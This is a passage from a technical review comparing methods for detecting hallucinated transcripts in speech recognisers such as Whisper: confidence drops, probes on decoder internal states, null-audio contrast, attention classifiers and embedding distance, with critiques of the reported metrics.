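Corpataux, Scius-Bertrand and Wolf (2026), in *Detecting Whisper Hallucinations with Local Confidence Contrasts*, looked at how confidence changes from one token to the next. Their "local confidence drop" is large when a token scores far below its neighbours. Ten tokens at 0.73 have the same geometric mean as nine at 0.98 and one at 0.05, but only the second sequence contains a drop, of 0.93 in one step. The measure also captures information that the minimum confidence doesn't. A token at 0.30 is only a small drop in a mumbled stretch where the other tokens score about 0.35, but a large one between two tokens at 0.98.

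Corpataux and colleagues gave this measure and other features to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. On FLEURS it reached an average precision of 0.64 and consistently beat their baseline. Average precision summarises the precision-recall curve, and random guessing would score the share of cases that are hallucinations. A score of 0.64 would therefore be excellent if 5% of cases were hallucinations and poor if 60% were.

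Confidence can also drop suddenly on in-distribution audio, for example when a name has two equally plausible spellings. Once the decoder is in a repetitive loop, its confidence may not drop at all.

### What the decoder's internal states reveal

Before the softmax, each decoder layer represents the current step as a long list of numbers. In *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, Jasiński, Barański and colleagues tested whether these numbers contain signs of hallucination that the probabilities lack. Their test is valuable because it used real speech and people had marked the hallucinations by hand. Of the 3,611 transcripts that Whisper large-v3 had produced from company earnings calls, 858 (23.8%) contained a hallucination.

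A classifier that used only Whisper's built-in scores had an F1 score of just 23.6%. The paper's other results imply that roughly 15% to 18% of the test transcripts were hallucinations, so flagging every transcript would have scored between 26% and 30%. But F1 depends on the threshold as well as the ranking, and a classifier with weak evidence and few positive examples tends to flag very little. Jasiński and colleagues don't give an AUROC for the built-in scores, which may rank transcripts better than the F1 score suggests.

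Their best classifier for the internal states was a recurrent network that processed the states from two middle layers over the entire transcript, in both directions. It had an F1 score of 65.5% and an AUROC of 87.6% in cross-validation, and 62.1% and 85.0% on the separate test set. One passage gives the higher figures as test results, but the final comparison and the conclusion use 62.1%. On the test set, the classifier caught two-thirds of the hallucinations, and 58% of its flags were correct.

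The alternatives that used only the text did much worse unless they had a correct transcript for comparison.

| Detector | F1 with a correct transcript | F1 without one |
|---|---|---|
| Text features, such as speaking rate and repetition | 62.8% | 37.7% |
| Large language model | 58.7% | 32.8% |
| Decoder states | Not needed | 62.1% |

Two checks did little better than chance here, though both seem well suited to Whisper. Looking for repetition had an AUROC of 50.3%, partly because only 18 transcripts contained loops. Searching for the stock phrases that Whisper writes when nobody is speaking had an AUROC of 53.8%. Invented text in real speech evidently differs from invented text in silence, so a filter that works on one may fail on the other.

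Jasiński and colleagues found that the text classifier, the language model and the decoder-state classifier all missed the same 12% of hallucinations. Nearly all of these were single inserted words such as "was" or "The". Two of the detectors had the correct transcript, but an extra word alone doesn't show whether the decoder invented it or misheard a sound. The decoder-state classifier found 59% of single-word hallucinations. It did better on longer clips, finding 75% of the hallucinations in those over eight seconds.

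Averaging the internal states over all steps worked better than taking their maximum values. Jasiński and colleagues conclude that hallucinations change the states throughout a transcript rather than in isolated spikes. Corpataux and colleagues find nearly the opposite for token confidence, where hallucinations show up as local breaks. Both could be right, since a decoder's internal state might change for a whole invented phrase while only the first word gets a low probability.

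*Beyond Transcription* (2025) reports higher figures from a simpler method, which applies a linear probe (a classifier that takes a weighted sum of its inputs) to only the state at the end-of-transcript token. The probe's accuracy was 93.4% on LibriSpeech and 88.1% when the researchers repeated the experiment on Common Voice. However, it only had to separate error-free transcripts from those with the highest word error rates, so the test left out moderately bad transcripts. The paper also treats a high error rate as a sign of hallucination, although a decoder can misrecognize many words without inventing anything.

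The internal states also differ between speech and other sounds. *Beyond Transcription* found that a linear probe could tell the two apart from Whisper's decoder states, even when Whisper wrote confident text for both. Aparin and colleagues found similar information in the encoder, with more of it in the deeper layers. The internal states therefore often contain evidence that the input isn't speech before the softmax produces a high probability.

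Neither Jasiński and colleagues nor *Beyond Transcription* reports training a classifier on one source and testing it on another. The small estimator also used the decoder's internal states, so its results on new sources are a reason for caution about these classifiers.

### Does the transcript depend on the audio?

A decoder that relies on the audio should behave differently when the audio is removed. *Residual Stream Contrast* turns this into a test for Whisper that needs no training. The test runs the decoder twice over the same finished transcript, first with the real recording and then with null audio, and measures how much the decoder's internal states change. If they barely change, the decoder could have written the same text without the recording.

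This is one of the few methods that have been compared directly with mean confidence. On 1,663 examples, its AUROC for detecting hallucinations was 5.1 percentage points higher than that of the average log probability. At a false alarm rate of 5%, its detection rate was 18.6 percentage points higher. On a stricter subset of 325 examples, its AUROC was 94.8%.

The test should work best on text that the decoder generated without using the recording. It may miss ordinary mishearings, because a decoder that writes "trained" for "trading" is still responding to the sound. It could also raise false alarms on correct but highly predictable phrases, because the decoder can predict them with little information from the audio.

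Waldendorf and colleagues looked for similar evidence in the attention weights of Qwen-2-Audio and Voxtral-3B. One of their measures is the share of attention that goes to the audio, $A_{\text{audio}}$, as opposed to the text already written, $A_{\text{text}}$:

$$r = \frac{A_{\text{audio}}}{A_{\text{audio}} + A_{\text{text}}}$$

The others measure how similar the attention to the audio is from one step to the next, and how widely the attention spreads over the audio and over the text. Some attention heads normally move through the recording as the transcript grows. In one hallucinated example, such a head returned to the start of the recording and stayed there, which makes its attention similar from one step to the next.

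Waldendorf and colleagues averaged each head's measures over the transcript, then trained a simple classifier on these averages from 40,000 clips of European Parliament speeches. They tested it on other parliamentary speeches and on CALLHOME, a collection of telephone conversations. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for the version that used all the heads.

| Model | Test audio | Hallucination rate | Perplexity | Attention classifier |
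|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2-Audio | Parliament | About 3% | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Qwen-2-Audio | Telephone | 20.6% | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Voxtral-3B | Parliament | About 3% | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Voxtral-3B | Telephone | 15.8% | 0.56 | 0.55 |

The attention classifier clearly did better on familiar audio, but its advantage disappeared on telephone conversations. For Qwen-2-Audio, it flagged 76% of the telephone clips, although only 20.6% contained hallucinations. For Voxtral-3B, a smaller version with 99 features generalized better, scoring 0.64 on the telephone clips, compared with 0.59 for mean entropy.

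Waldendorf and colleagues attribute Qwen-2-Audio's false alarms mainly to a badly placed threshold, because the area under the curve was about as large on telephone calls as on parliamentary speeches. But random guessing would score about 0.03 on the speeches and 0.21 on the calls, so the ranking was probably worse on the calls. Their claim that perplexity works better on noisy speech has the same problem, since its rise from 0.49 to 0.69 may only reflect how much more common hallucinations were.

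The labels are another limitation, because an automatic rule assigned them using word error rate and a measure of changed meaning. In a sample that people had checked, 97.9% of the transcripts the rule marked as hallucinations were correctly marked, but it found only 44.3% of all the hallucinations. Training and testing therefore covered mainly severe cases. The classifiers also transferred poorly to speech translation, where Waldendorf and colleagues measured areas under the curve of 0.15 and 0.08, compared with 0.05 for guessing.

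### Distance from the training data

All the methods so far look for bad transcripts. A distance-based detector looks for unusual inputs, which is closer to the original goal. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, developed one for networks that summarise or translate text. They averaged the encoder's final-layer vectors to get one vector $\mathbf{z}$ for each input, called an embedding. They then calculated the mean $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the embeddings of many training inputs, and measured how far a new input was from them:

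$$d(\mathbf{z}) = (\mathbf{z}-\boldsymbol{\mu})^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\mathbf{z}-\boldsymbol{\mu})$$

The Mahalanobis distance accounts for how much each feature normally varies. If the features are independent, a deviation of 6 adds 9 to the squared distance when the feature's standard deviation is 2, but only 0.25 when it is 12.

Ren and colleagues improved the measure by subtracting the input's distance from a broad background collection, such as general web text. A generally unusual input is far from both the training data and the background, so the subtraction removes much of that shared distance. The result shows which of the two the input is closer to. The table compares AUROCs for detecting text from new sources.

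| Task and training data | New source | Perplexity | Distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of BBC news | CNN and Daily Mail news | 42.4% | 65.1% | 82.8% |
| Summaries of BBC news | Reddit stories | 90.9% | 97.4% | 99.8% |
| English–French translation | Computing texts | 34.3% | 82.8% | 95.9% |
| English–French translation | Medical texts | 36.3% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| English–French translation | Reddit comments | 63.3% | 66.8% | 94.3% |
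| English–French translation | Legal texts | 39.2% | 51.1% | 38.9% |

Perplexity was often worse than guessing, while relative distance worked well on everything except the legal texts. Those texts shared more of their vocabulary with the training data than any other new source, and the network translated them well, so failing to flag them does little harm even though they come from a new source.

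Distance is a poor guide to output quality on familiar inputs. Ren and colleagues had people rate summaries and measured how closely each score's ranking agreed with the ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. On the familiar articles, which came from the BBC, agreement was 0.256 for perplexity and 0.053 for the relative distance of the output. When they pooled familiar and unfamiliar articles, relative distance did better than perplexity, at 0.385 compared with 0.300. Adding the two scores' percentile ranks gave 0.415 on the pooled articles and 0.250 on the familiar ones. This fits the distinction between unfamiliar audio and wrong transcripts, because distance measures the first and perplexity the second, and a user may need both.

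Ren and colleagues expect the method to work for other kinds of input, but they tested only text. Others have tried distance measures on audio, but not with a speech recogniser. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Dialect Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (2023) used them to detect dialects missing from a dialect classifier's training data. *AP-OOD* (2026) tested several on a classifier of machine sounds. The nearest equivalent for speech recognition is the small extra network that Hendrycks and Gimpel trained on a phone recogniser's internal layers, but it learned from examples of artificial noise instead of measuring distance.

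With a recogniser like Whisper, an outside developer can't calculate the mean and covariance of the training audio, because it hasn't been released. The developer could use ordinary recordings from their own service instead, but the distance would then measure how unusual a recording is for that service, and a recording that is unusual there may still closely resemble the recogniser's training audio.

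Second, a single mean describes varied data badly. *Rainproof* (2022) found that the embeddings of a translation network form several clusters, while the Mahalanobis distance assumes only one. Suppose a recogniser's English recordings cluster around −10 on some feature and its Chinese recordings around +10. The mean is 0, so an out-of-distribution recording at 0 looks more typical than any of the English or Chinese speech. Measuring the distance to the nearest training examples avoids this assumption, but in *AP-OOD*'s translation tests its AUROC was 94.3% on computing texts and only 54.8% on legal texts.

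### Cost, data and evidence

The table leaves out two options with narrower uses. Measuring ensemble disagreement requires running several recognisers, and it added little on audiobook models. For clips without speech, a voice activity detector or the no-speech probability is simpler than any method in the table. The results come from different recordings, tasks and measures, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

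| Signal | Extra cost | Data needed | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy or minimum probability | Almost none | Clips to set a threshold | The minimum beat the mean for single words from Whisper; entropy was about equal to perplexity |
| Local confidence drop | Very low | Labelled hallucinations | Average precision of 0.64 on FLEURS |
| Small trained estimator | Low | Transcribed speech, ideally from the new source | Equal error rate on TED talks fell from 47.66% to 23.17%; another estimator lost to softmax on five of eight new sources |
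| Retrained Whisper-large | A second large decoder | About 1,700 hours of transcribed speech | Better than softmax on all eight new sources |
| Decoder states | A small network and access to the model's internals | Hallucinations labelled by people | AUROC of 85.0% on real speech; not tested on a new source |
| Contrast with null audio | An extra decoder pass and access to internals | None for training | AUROC 5.1 points above average log probability |
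| Attention maps | Extra memory and access to internals | 40,000 transcribed clips | Beat perplexity on parliamentary speech; results on telephone calls depended on the model |
| Embedding distance | Very low, with access to internals | Thousands of training and background examples | Beat perplexity on most new text sources; apparently untested on speech recognisers |
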